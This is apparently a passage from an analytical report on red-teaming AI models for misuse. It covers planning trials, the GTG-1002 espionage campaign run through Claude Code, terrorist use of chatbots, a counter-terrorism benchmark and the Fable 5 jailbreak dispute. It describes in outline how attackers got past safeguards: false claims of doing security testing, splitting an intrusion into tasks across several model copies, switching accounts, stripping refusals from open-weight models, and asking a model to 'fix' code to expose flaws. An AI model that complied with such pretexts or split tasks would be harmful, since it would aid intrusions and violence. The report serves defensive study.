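| Unit of success | A harmful answer or action | A plan likely to achieve the aim |
| Alternatives open to the attacker | Usually another approach to the same model | Another model, older tools, an accomplice or a different crime |
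| Resources | Accounts, expertise and computing | Money, people, skills, contacts and equipment |
| Fear of detection | Usually none | Part of the scenario, though the players are in no danger |
| Time | Set by the release schedule | Set by what the attacker can afford |
| Output | An attack success rate and flaws to repair | A plan, the reasons behind it and an estimate of uplift |

Suppose three people want to steal money from a medium-sized company, and a developer wants to know whether its new model would help them.

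In an evaluation run by the developer, testers send the model 100 requests for help with fraud and network intrusion. When it refuses a request, they disguise it and try again. The model gives useful help with two. The engineers study those two answers, adjust the safeguards and test again. The test takes little effort to repeat and shows them exactly what to repair.

In a planning trial, the players have $10,000 and one month. Their characters want to avoid prison, and one used to work in an accounts department. They reject breaking into a company's network because none of them has the skills and a hired hacker might cheat them. Instead, they decide to pose as a supplier and persuade the company to send a payment to the wrong account. They ask the model to polish business letters and summarise public information about the company. Neither request looks suspicious or resembles the 100 requests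 in the developer's test.

A second team has the same characters but no model. It chooses the same fraud and spends two more days on the letters. If other pairs of teams produced similar results, the developer would learn that its safeguards had hardly affected this plan, that the model's uplift was a couple of days' work, and that the players' main worry was how to receive the money without being identified, a problem the model had not solved. The targeted company could probably do more to stop the fraud by phoning its supplier before changing payment details than the developer could by making the model refuse more requests.

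The developer would still need the original test, because a planning trial shows only what its players chose, and a few teams cannot represent everyone who might want to rob a company. Another team of three that included a capable hacker might choose to break into the network, and the two useful answers could then matter a great deal.

### Players who think like themselves

Role-players are prone to mirror-imaging, the mistake of assuming that an adversary thinks as they do. RAND's researchers approached the attacker's role as researchers would. One internet-only cell used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario, which is natural for an analyst, but a real group would already have chosen its own aim. Other cells decided that the stated aim was out of reach and settled for less. The most successful cell did well by reading the academic literature, and it is unclear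 how many terrorists would have the patience or training to do that.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may not have known enough to imitate real attackers, but say they mainly wanted to know whether a model could supply the missing knowledge. Random assignment makes the participants with and without a model equally unlike real attackers, so the difference between the groups may be a fair estimate of uplift even if all the plans are unrealistic.

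A trial can anticipate real attackers only if its players use the model much as attackers would, and random assignment doesn't ensure that they do. An attacker who can't follow a scientific paper might ask the model about every step, and gain more from it than a researcher does or be misled by it more often. An attacker who worries that the developer keeps records might not use it at all.

Amazon's written profiles were meant to help participants see the plot through the attacker's eyes. All the groups received them, so the trial can't show whether they changed how anyone planned. The organisers also chose the weapon and the target, which are the attacker's most revealing choices. If left to choose, most violent people would probably pick something simpler. A terrorism database that Mouton and colleagues cite lists only 36 biological attacks among nearly 210,000 over 50 years.

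Organisers disagree about how much freedom to give the players. Gupta and colleagues want scenarios and criteria fixed in advance, because trials can't be compared otherwise. Mouton and colleagues warn that real threats often differ from predicted ones, so too much standardisation leaves defenders ready only for the attacks they predicted. But they also found that differences between cells obscured the effect of the models, and recommend reducing those differences in future.

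One trial can achieve both aims. The organisers could fix the scoring and the attackers' goal and resources, then let the players choose their methods. They would need many more teams, because teams that use different methods are harder to compare. They could also recruit people who have investigated such crimes, and brief the players on how known attackers behave, as testers of European banks do.

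### Whether the plans would work

Planning trials measure whether a plan is plausible to a knowledgeable reader. Plausibility serves as a proxy for feasibility, which is whether the people in the scenario could carry out the plan with what they have.

The ratings in Amazon's trial show how uncertain that substitute is. Technical experts gave the biological plans made with the model an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while experts on terrorism, crime and security gave the same plans 19.6%. An expert on terrorism may not notice that the biology is wrong, and a biologist may approve a plan that the police would quickly discover.

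Both kinds of expert may also overestimate the attackers. On average, they gave the radiological plans a 21% chance of causing mass casualties. Gupta and colleagues compared this with 42 recorded radiological plots, none of which caused 100 or more casualties. By the rule of three, no successes in 42 attempts suggests a true rate below about 7%. A student with a model might plan better in a day than real plotters did, but the experts were probably too generous.

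Amazon set some of its thresholds from the historical record and compared the experts' estimates with them, so if experts routinely rate plans too highly, a model can cross such a threshold without helping anyone. The comparison between plans made with and without the model is more reliable, because the same experts judged both and any general tendency to overrate plans would largely cancel out.

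The laboratory trial was a rare chance to check expert judgement against an outcome. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to predict the results. The forecasters expected the models to help novices far more than they did. Hong and colleagues report that the overall forecasts for the central tasks were 12% success without models and 27% with them. At 27%, about 21 of the 77 people with models would have finished, but only four did.

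Researchers could check planning trials in a similar way, by taking plans with high and low scores, replacing the dangerous parts with harmless equivalents, and having new participants try to carry out individual steps. If steps from the high-scoring plans succeeded no more often than steps from the low-scoring ones, the scores would be a poor measure of feasibility. Such a test is easier for computer crime, where a team could carry out its whole plan on a practice network whose defenders don't know an attack is coming.

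Organisers could test the role-playing against past cases. They could give players the aims, money and skills of a real group without naming it, and see whether the players choose the method that the group chose. They could also mix disguised versions of real plots with the players' plans and ask the experts which ones failed. The cases would have to be obscure, because players might recognise a famous plot and it might appear in a model's training data.

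The simplest check would be for a developer to write down, before each release, which kinds of attackers it expects to use the model, what they will use it for and how much time the model will save them. A year later, the developer could compare those predictions with the accounts it had banned.

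## What recorded attackers have done with AI models

The users that developers ban are the best-documented part of a much larger group who misuse AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish threat intelligence reports about the users they catch. Police, courts and researchers who interview former fighters add cases that the companies missed. Each source covers some kinds of attacker better than others, so together they are a better guide to what attackers have done than to how often they do it.

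### How misuse comes to light

Most published cases begin with a developer's own monitoring. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence staff. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that the most common use was making tools for attacks, such as malware. About 560 of the accounts (67.3%) had done this.

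Careless criminals are overrepresented among banned accounts. Suppose 1,000 careless criminals and 100 careful ones use a model, and the developer catches half of the careless ones but only one in 20 of the careful ones. It will ban 500 careless criminals and five careful ones. Careful criminals then make up 1% of the bans but 9% of the criminals, and they may do the most damage.

Choosing which cases to publish introduces a different bias. Anthropic wrote, in a passage quoted by the radio station WDBO, that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. Someone who reads only the case studies will therefore overestimate how inventive attackers are. The two biases do not cancel out, because the reports may omit both routine fraudsters who were banned and careful spies who were not.

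Each company also sees only the activity on its own service, and nobody can monitor an open-weight model that an attacker runs on a private computer. In *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), the director of the London-based non-profit Tech Against Terrorism points out that such an attacker needs no account, leaves no logs with a provider and cannot be banned. The attacker can also remove the model's trained refusals, though this sometimes makes it less capable.

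This gap in the evidence may be growing. Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Hadley cites a British and American government evaluation in which K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. A criminal who is satisfied with a somewhat weaker model can therefore use K3 and avoid appearing in any developer's report.

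Court cases depend less on what developers choose to disclose, but Hadley calls arrests and prosecutions a lagging indicator because they concern conduct from months or years earlier and include only people the authorities charged.

### The espionage campaign known as GTG-1002

The most discussed case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of them.

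The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They chose the targets and built software that split each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Claude surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses, broke into systems, collected login details and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators mostly used freely available security-testing tools rather than their own malware.

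To get past Claude's training, the attackers claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was taking part in defensive testing. Many of the separate tasks would have looked normal in such a test. The attackers didn't tell any copy of Claude the purpose of the whole operation.

#### How much the model did

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation's tactical work. The company based this on the operation's pace, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. At its busiest, the system made several requests per second, far more than a person could type. People decided when to move from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen login details, and which data to take.

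Anthropic gives two examples of how Claude and people divided the work. Finding and exploiting a weakness took Claude one to four hours and a person two to ten minutes. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and a person five to twenty minutes. People accounted for roughly 3–5% of the time in both examples, less than the 10–20% of the work that Anthropic estimates they did across the whole campaign. Setting up the operation and checking results might explain the difference.

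The share of work done by the model does not measure its uplift. An ordinary scanning program also performs nearly all the operations in a scan, but nobody would say it ran the attack. Estimating the uplift would require knowing how many more people the group would have needed without Claude, or how many fewer organisations it could have attacked. Anthropic gives neither figure.

Claude also made the operators' work harder, because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, so they had to check everything. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had a similar problem with false information, but skilled hackers can test a stolen password in seconds.

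#### Detection and response

The pretext worked long enough to start the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company spent ten days investigating and banned accounts as it identified them. It notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities and improved its classifiers for detecting cyber misuse. It published its report on 13 November, about two months after it first detected the activity.

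In this case, monitoring across many requests detected the misuse that the model's refusals had failed to stop, but not quickly enough to prevent the intrusions. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had handed its access to some networks to other teams, and banning the accounts would not have removed those teams.

#### What outside experts doubted

Security specialists soon questioned the account, especially the claim about autonomy (Ars Technica, *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, 2025). In PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, asks to see logs. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that experts disagreed about how independently the model had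 worked.

Others complained that the account was of little practical use. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a consultant objected that Anthropic had not given defenders a single indicator of compromise, a technical trace, such as a known malicious address, that other organisations could look for in their own records. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, thought existing defences would probably detect the freely available tools anyway.

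A columnist for SC Media noted that companies usually coordinate with government agencies when they disclose state espionage, and that victims' statements and independent analysis normally support such disclosures. Without this evidence, outsiders cannot check who was responsible or whether the 80–90% figure is right. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and its investigators capable.

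Even with these criticisms, Anthropic's description of the pretext is more credible than its estimate of autonomy, which depends on how one counts, since Anthropic had records of what the operators typed and it was embarrassing to admit that a simple false identity had fooled its model. The pretext and the division of the work are also the most useful parts of the account for people who design red-team exercises.

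### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop lists the report's seven subjects: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers.

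In three cases, attackers used the same developer's models for network attacks. One was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, similar in scale to GTG-1002. In another, Chinese undergraduates ran what CyberScoop calls an "exploit foundry". In the third, people affiliated with ShinyHunters, a criminal hacking group, carried out breaches.

Anthropic concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. It had similarly found from the 832 banned accounts that orchestration, or how well someone organised the model's work, now distinguished high-risk users better than technical skill did. GTG-1002 fits this pattern, because its operators wrote software to coordinate ordinary tools. But it is poor evidence that skill no longer matters, since a well-funded state group presumably had plenty of it.

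The report also covers activity other than network attacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions state surveillance and weapons software, with cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anthropic also accused Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. According to WDBO, Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, and strengthened its safeguards against such work in its latest models. Attempts at the most feared kinds of misuse are therefore not entirely hypothetical, although the blocked research is not evidence that anyone could have completed a weapon.

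### Terrorism and other violence

The most detailed evidence about a terrorist organisation comes from interviews rather than from a developer's records. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's factions in northeast Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that, according to the interviewees, both major factions had used AI to identify captured equipment, repair weapons, design explosive devices, plan attacks and afterwards review what had gone wrong. The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

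The factions had organised their use of AI in a way that few red-team exercises imitate. Foreign jihadists trained selected commanders and supplied laptops. Specialist units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, and ordinary fighters passed questions up to these units. When a chatbot refused, users could ask an outside trainer for help or switch to another account. In an interview in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich said the groups had "really institutionalised" their use of AI.

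Some requests concerned ordinary military problems. ADF Magazine reports, for example, that commanders asked AI how to cross defensive trenches around army bases. Other requests, such as those about explosives, were clearly ones that safeguards should block. Former members said AI had helped them make more powerful bombs and use smaller, better-coordinated units.

Nobody has measured these benefits independently. According to HSToday, the study does not estimate how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI enabled attacks the group could not otherwise have carried out. Former fighters may credit a chatbot with improvements that came from experience, and a sample of 27 people who left the group cannot represent all its remaining members.

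The dates of the interviews are also uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places most of them in 2023 and 2024, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) places them in 2025 and 2026. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024. On any of these accounts, most of what the interviewees described involved models that are now old, and the study did not test whether the methods would work against current safeguards.

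#### People acting alone

Some people who planned violence alone also used chatbots. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, lists three cases from 2025. A man who died by suicide in an explosion in Las Vegas used AI in his planning. A 16-year-old who carried out a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, used it to draft a manifesto and prepare for the attack. In New York, a man arrested for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks claimed AI had helped him make it. GNET cautions that AI's effect on each case is hard to determine.

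A later attack in Canada shows the limits of banning an account. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, OpenAI had banned the future attacker for violating its policies. It decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold for informing the police because they did not show "credible and imminent planning". The attacker opened a second account and kept using the chatbot before the attack.

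Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. By July 2026 the list had more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. AI did not necessarily cause those deaths, because in some cases the attacker might have found the same information with a search engine or attacked anyway.

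#### How much this changes terrorism

Sceptics argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that many warnings rest on worst-case scenarios rather than demonstrated use. They expect terrorists to keep choosing cheap, reliable and simple technologies. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* gives some reasons for this preference. Many groups are short of money and technical experts, and experimenting with new technology exposes them to surveillance.

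Hadley accepts most of this argument but thinks terrorists with conservative tastes might well choose an open-weight model without refusals, because it is cheap, adaptable and hard to detect. This is a plausible prediction, but Boko Haram's members mostly described using commercial chatbots. CSIS also notes that AI lets people with less training do a wider range of work, which matters most to groups without experts.

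Juelich's interviews support parts of both positions. Two armed factions seem to have adopted AI quickly and systematically, but mainly to get better at what they already did, which can still kill many people. A safeguard against new kinds of weapons would do little to stop a group from using a chatbot to coordinate a conventional raid.

### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism listed about 150 ways in which terrorists could misuse AI and tested 26 of them in a pilot. It sent nearly 2,500 requests, based on real terrorist uses, to 27 models, 23 of which were open-weight. It announced the results on 1 July in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026).

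Each request was a single question in English, with no jailbreak and no second attempt. The testers wrote versions with an openly harmful purpose, no particular purpose, and a research purpose. To judge uplift, they had an agent search the web for the same information, then compared the model's answer with what a competent person could have found in about the same time.

About a third of the answers gave usable help beyond the search results. The models fully refused 57% of the requests. For another 15%, they began with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases, like the one Nguyen and colleagues tested, could count these answers as safe.

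Claiming to be a researcher raised the share of requests the models answered from 17% to 42%, although the technical content was the same. With hundreds of requests in each version, the gap is too large to be due to chance. GTG-1002 had exploited the same weakness by claiming to do defensive testing.

Protection also varied by subject:

| Subject of the request | Approximate result |
|---|---|
| Explosives | 80% refused |
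| Edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons, obtaining firearms | one-third refused |
| Avoiding detection, planning with agents, autonomous operations | two-thirds answered |

Hadley infers that developers built safeguards around the questions they expected. The pattern fits this explanation, but it may also arise partly because some requests are harder to judge than others. A question about avoiding surveillance could come from a journalist or someone hiding from a violent partner. Few people have a harmless reason to ask for bomb-making instructions.

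The averages overstate how often the best-protected models answered requests. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked as the safest. Third parties had removed the refusals from two models in the pilot, which answered 89% and 100% of the requests. If every model received the same number of requests, these two added about seven percentage points to the average. Each model received only about 90 requests, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

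Hadley calls the results a lower bound because real users can rephrase a request and try again. This is reasonable for what a persistent user could get from the models, but terrorists may get less help in practice, since a developer may ban them and they may not be able to use the answers. Tech Against Terrorism has an interest in the benchmark's adoption because it offers to help developers build its list into their tests. But the list was written by people who study terrorism, and it covers activities that a general test of dangerous knowledge would miss.

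### How the record compares with what red teams assume

The table compares common assumptions in the exercises with the behaviour of recorded attackers.

| Common assumption in tests | Recorded behaviour | Did tests anticipate it? | How firm the comparison is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers need clever jailbreaks | Many use a plausible pretext or ordinary requests; some learn jailbreaks | Largely | Firm that both occur, weak on how often |
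| An attacker works on one model | Boko Haram's factions used several | Rarely | Moderate, and mostly from one study |
| An attack takes one session and one account | Some attackers return for days or months and change accounts | Rarely | Fairly firm, from several kinds of source |
| The main danger is a catastrophe | Published cases include much hacking, extortion and fraud | Partly | Weak on proportions |
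| A model gives advice | Agents also carry out intrusions | Yes, though the speed of adoption surprised Anthropic | Firm that it happened, disputed on autonomy |

#### Jailbreaks and pretexts

GTG-1002's pretext should not have surprised anyone, because red teams had known for years that a false identity could work. Role-play was among the most successful strategies at DEF CON in 2023, and Scale AI's graders give no credit for a claim to be a professional tester. GNET reports that, in tests from February 2026, the company Alice got dangerous answers about weapons from frontier models through convincing conversation, without technical jailbreaks.

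The way the work was divided was harder to test for. Graders who read whole conversations, as Scale's do, would still miss a job split among several copies of the model, because no single conversation contains all of it. A tester would have to combine records from all the copies, as Anthropic's investigators eventually did.

Elaborate jailbreaks still matter, since Boko Haram's trainers taught commanders to use them and GTG-1002 might have needed one if its pretext had failed. Published cases do not show whether attackers use jailbreaks or routine questions more often, because a jailbreak looks odd and developers are more likely to notice it.

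#### Several models

Tests usually measure whether one model refuses, but an attacker can try a refused request on another model. Suppose six chatbots each refuse a request 90% of the time. If their refusals were independent, all six would refuse only 53% of the time (0.9^6), and the attacker would have a 47% chance of getting at least one answer. In practice, chatbots often refuse the same requests, so the true chance would be lower than 47%, but still higher than the 10% measured by testing any one model.

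Comparisons such as FAR.AI's leaderboard show an attacker's easiest option but do not test how someone might combine models, for example by using a well-protected one for harmless work and a weaker one for the rest. The interviews with former Boko Haram members show that the group used several services, but not how it divided its questions among them. It is unclear whether GTG-1002 also used other models, because Anthropic could see only the group's activity on Claude.

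#### Persistence and many accounts

The evidence that attackers keep coming back is stronger, because it comes from a developer's investigation, interviews with former fighters and a ban in Canada. GTG-1002's campaigns continued across sessions over several days, and Anthropic had to identify and ban more than one account. Boko Haram's specialist units treated blocked accounts as routine.

Most exercises don't test account bans. OpenAI, for example, switched off its bans for AISI's testers. These exercises therefore provide little evidence about whether a company could recognise a banned group that returned under new names.

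#### Routine crime and catastrophe

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes large-scale extortion with Claude Code, North Koreans who used Claude to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with basic coding skills who sold ransomware. These crimes resemble the plots that role-players devise when they start from a financial motive.

GNET argues that AI developers focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that escape human control, and give too little attention to terrorists. Hadley makes a similar complaint about fraud and child sexual exploitation. Both have a point about the range of tests. Models' low refusal rate on the benchmark's requests about firearms and knives suggests that developers have neglected some ordinary violence.

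But the record cannot show that developers have chosen the wrong priorities. A single successful biological attack could kill more people than thousands of smaller crimes, so biological risks may deserve extensive testing even if attempts are rare. Attempts may also be rare partly because the safeguards deter people. The 832 accounts also cannot show how much misuse is routine, because Anthropic selected only accounts that had broken its cyber rules.

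#### From advice to action

Capability tests gave some warning that agents could carry out attacks. Anthropic writes that its evaluations had found cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and that it had expected attackers to use them. The company was surprised by how quickly they did so at scale. The tests had measured what the model could do, but forecasting misuse also required estimating how soon someone would build the software to organise it.

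### Turning cases into tests

Developers already use some of what they learn. After analysing the 832 accounts, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users. It also extended its probes, which check values inside the model and take little compute, to cover more of those users' behaviour. These changes protect Anthropic's own service first, so other developers and defenders still need a description of the behaviour that they can use.

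MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has added GTG-1002 to ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' methods. The entry describes the targets, the use of Claude Code and the false identities, so a red team can build a similar attack into an exercise. It closely follows Anthropic's account, so it is not independent confirmation. MITRE's companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems themselves, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. ATT&CK is therefore more useful for testing whether a company would notice intruders in its network, and ATLAS for testing whether they could get a model to help them.

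A tester could recreate GTG-1002 by keeping its aim, false identity and division of work, and replacing the victims with a practice network. The tester would run the new model with all its safeguards on and record how many tasks it completed, how many of its results were false, and how long the monitoring staff took to connect the accounts. As in any purple-team retest, a second test would need a different pretext, in case the model had only learned to distrust people who claim to work in security.

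How well outside testers can reconstruct an attack depends on how much the developer publishes. The 2025 account gave critics little technical detail, but Anthropic's September 2026 report includes pieces of malicious code and prompts, according to WDBO. These details give testers more to work with but may also help imitators.

Violent attacks have also prompted new tests. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark that the organisation is developing with the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against terrorist content online. Both organisations cite the Pirkkala stabbing as one reason for the work. The benchmark tests how chatbots behave in conversation, so it should detect a model that gradually encourages someone better than single questions would.

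Tests built from known cases have the same gaps as the cases. A developer that drew its tests only from its banned accounts would train its defences against people it had already caught, and would learn nothing about those who had moved to an open-weight model. Developers still need red-teamers to invent attacks, and can use the recorded cases to check whether those attacks resemble anything real attackers do.

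## What came to light after release

After a developer releases a model, outsiders can check the red team's conclusions. They outnumber the red team and attack the model with their own aims. Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case for comparing tests before release with findings after it. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 and switched it off three days later, when the US government reacted to a reported jailbreak.

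That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI also disclosed that models under test had themselves attacked real computer systems, whereas red-teaming for misuse focuses on people who would use a model against others.

### What testers had found in Fable 5

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners. Fable has extra classifiers that send risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The case for releasing Fable depended on those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, AISI and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards.

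Entrants in a public bounty had made about 100,000 jailbreak attempts by 5 June. Anthropic estimated that these took about 1,000 hours of work, an average of 36 seconds each. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Two jailbreaks each worked on a single task, and both tasks were among the simpler ones that defenders also carry out.

The public entrants spent the 1,000 hours attacking Opus 4.8 behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, although CyberScoop described this as testing of Fable 5. A private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. Entrants could not automate their attacks through an API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, but a paying customer with API access can do both.

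Some specialists got further:

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours | Answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | About two more days | Sometimes several steps of malicious agent work, but no reliable way through a long task |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | Exploited one flaw in the Firefox browser |
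| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Failed to obtain ransomware |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

AISI was still working on its attack when Anthropic released Fable 5. AISI warned that the times in its results did not measure how robust the model was compared with others. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and said that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

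Most of the testers worked on plainly hostile tasks, such as writing ransomware or taking over a target system. Anthropic had chosen tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would show that the safeguards had worked rather than that the model lacked the skill. This design was sensible for measuring protection against an intruder, but it gave much less information about requests that look like ordinary software maintenance.

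### The jailbreak reports and the order

Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions. He posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information already in public sources. Anthropic also said that talking the model out of its refusals did not disable the separate classifiers.

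Pliny and Anthropic were partly using the word "jailbreak" differently. Pliny meant getting past the model's refusals, while Anthropic meant getting past the whole product's safeguards. Anthropic added that a review of recent use had found no case of anyone circumventing the safeguards to get dangerous material. Outsiders cannot check this because only the company has the records.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found another weakness. Kahn (2026) describes it in *‘Fix this code’*, based on an account by Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's paper. Fable 5 refused to examine code for security flaws but agreed to repair the same code, which required it to find them. The researchers then manually turned its repairs into scripts for testing them. An attacker could use the same approach to find flaws, exploiting the overlap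 between defence and attack as GTG-1002 had done by posing as security testers.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon contacted administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The order arrived shortly after 5 p.m., and customers had lost access by about 10 p.m.

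According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It did not ban the models outright, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both for everyone. The law firm considers the order legally novel because the department had long held that remote access to software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

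On 26 June the government let selected American organisations that run critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Customers had used Fable 5 for three days before losing access to it for nearly three weeks.

### How serious was Amazon's finding?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to act and no earlier warning of a national security threat. The accounts differ on what officials had told Anthropic, but in both, the company did not withdraw the model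 voluntarily.

An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability. This is the government's best argument. A small hole in a very capable model's safeguards could matter more than a large one in a weaker model's, because an attacker may be able to widen it. AISI had needed only about two days to extend its jailbreak from single questions to some agent work. But this argument concerns what Amazon's technique might have led to, and officials published no evidence that it had exposed any of Mythos's unusual abilities.

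Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that it had not. The company tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that many less capable models could also identify them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

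Outside security specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. About 100 signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that other models, some of them open-source, could review code similarly and that the order deprived defenders of a useful tool. Moussouris, who also signed, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. If so, the other signatories were judging the general type of finding rather than the evidence itself.

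Several of the facts that matter most have only one source:

| Claim | Source | Support from others |
|---|---|---|
| The technique obtained help with repairing flawed code | Anthropic | Moussouris, who read the paper at Anthropic's request |
| Weaker models found the same flaws | Anthropic | The open letter makes a similar claim about code review in general |
| Every model tested could write the same demonstration | Anthropic | Anthropic's word alone |
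| A new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time | Anthropic | Anthropic's word alone, though the government lifted its controls |
| US government testers considered the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic | Anthropic's word alone |
| A group linked to China had already used the jailbreak | Unnamed sources quoted by Semafor | None, and Anthropic said officials had not raised it |

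Anthropic's comparison with other models is plausible, because the flaws were already known and the help was routine. An independent group with Amazon's paper could check the comparison in a few days, which would settle more than arguing about whether to call the technique a jailbreak.

### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour Amazon had reported. The 99% figure applies to that technique, so it does not measure how well the classifier would stop variations on it.

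Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would interrupt more harmless coding and debugging work, but did not say how much more. Programmers had already complained about the original version. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes an IBM researcher who said it rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Another specialist found that just asking for secure code triggered a block.

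When the classifier blocks a request, the product sends it to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's evidence. Unless Opus 4.8 also refuses, the repair mainly changes which model answers. This makes the repair less of a hindrance to both honest programmers and attackers.

Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defence, and said after Fable 5 returned that the restrictions were still slowing defenders down. Anthropic seems to have partly agreed. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it kept most of the restrictions on risky cyber work but allowed the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get similar help in June.

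### Whether the tests had failed

Testers had found this kind of weakness before release. AISI had obtained answers about finding and exploiting flaws, and Anthropic published the result on release day. Judging by the published descriptions, AISI's jailbreak was more serious than Amazon's, because it covered exploitation and could sometimes get an agent to take several malicious steps. The two successes in the public bounty had also involved work that defenders do.

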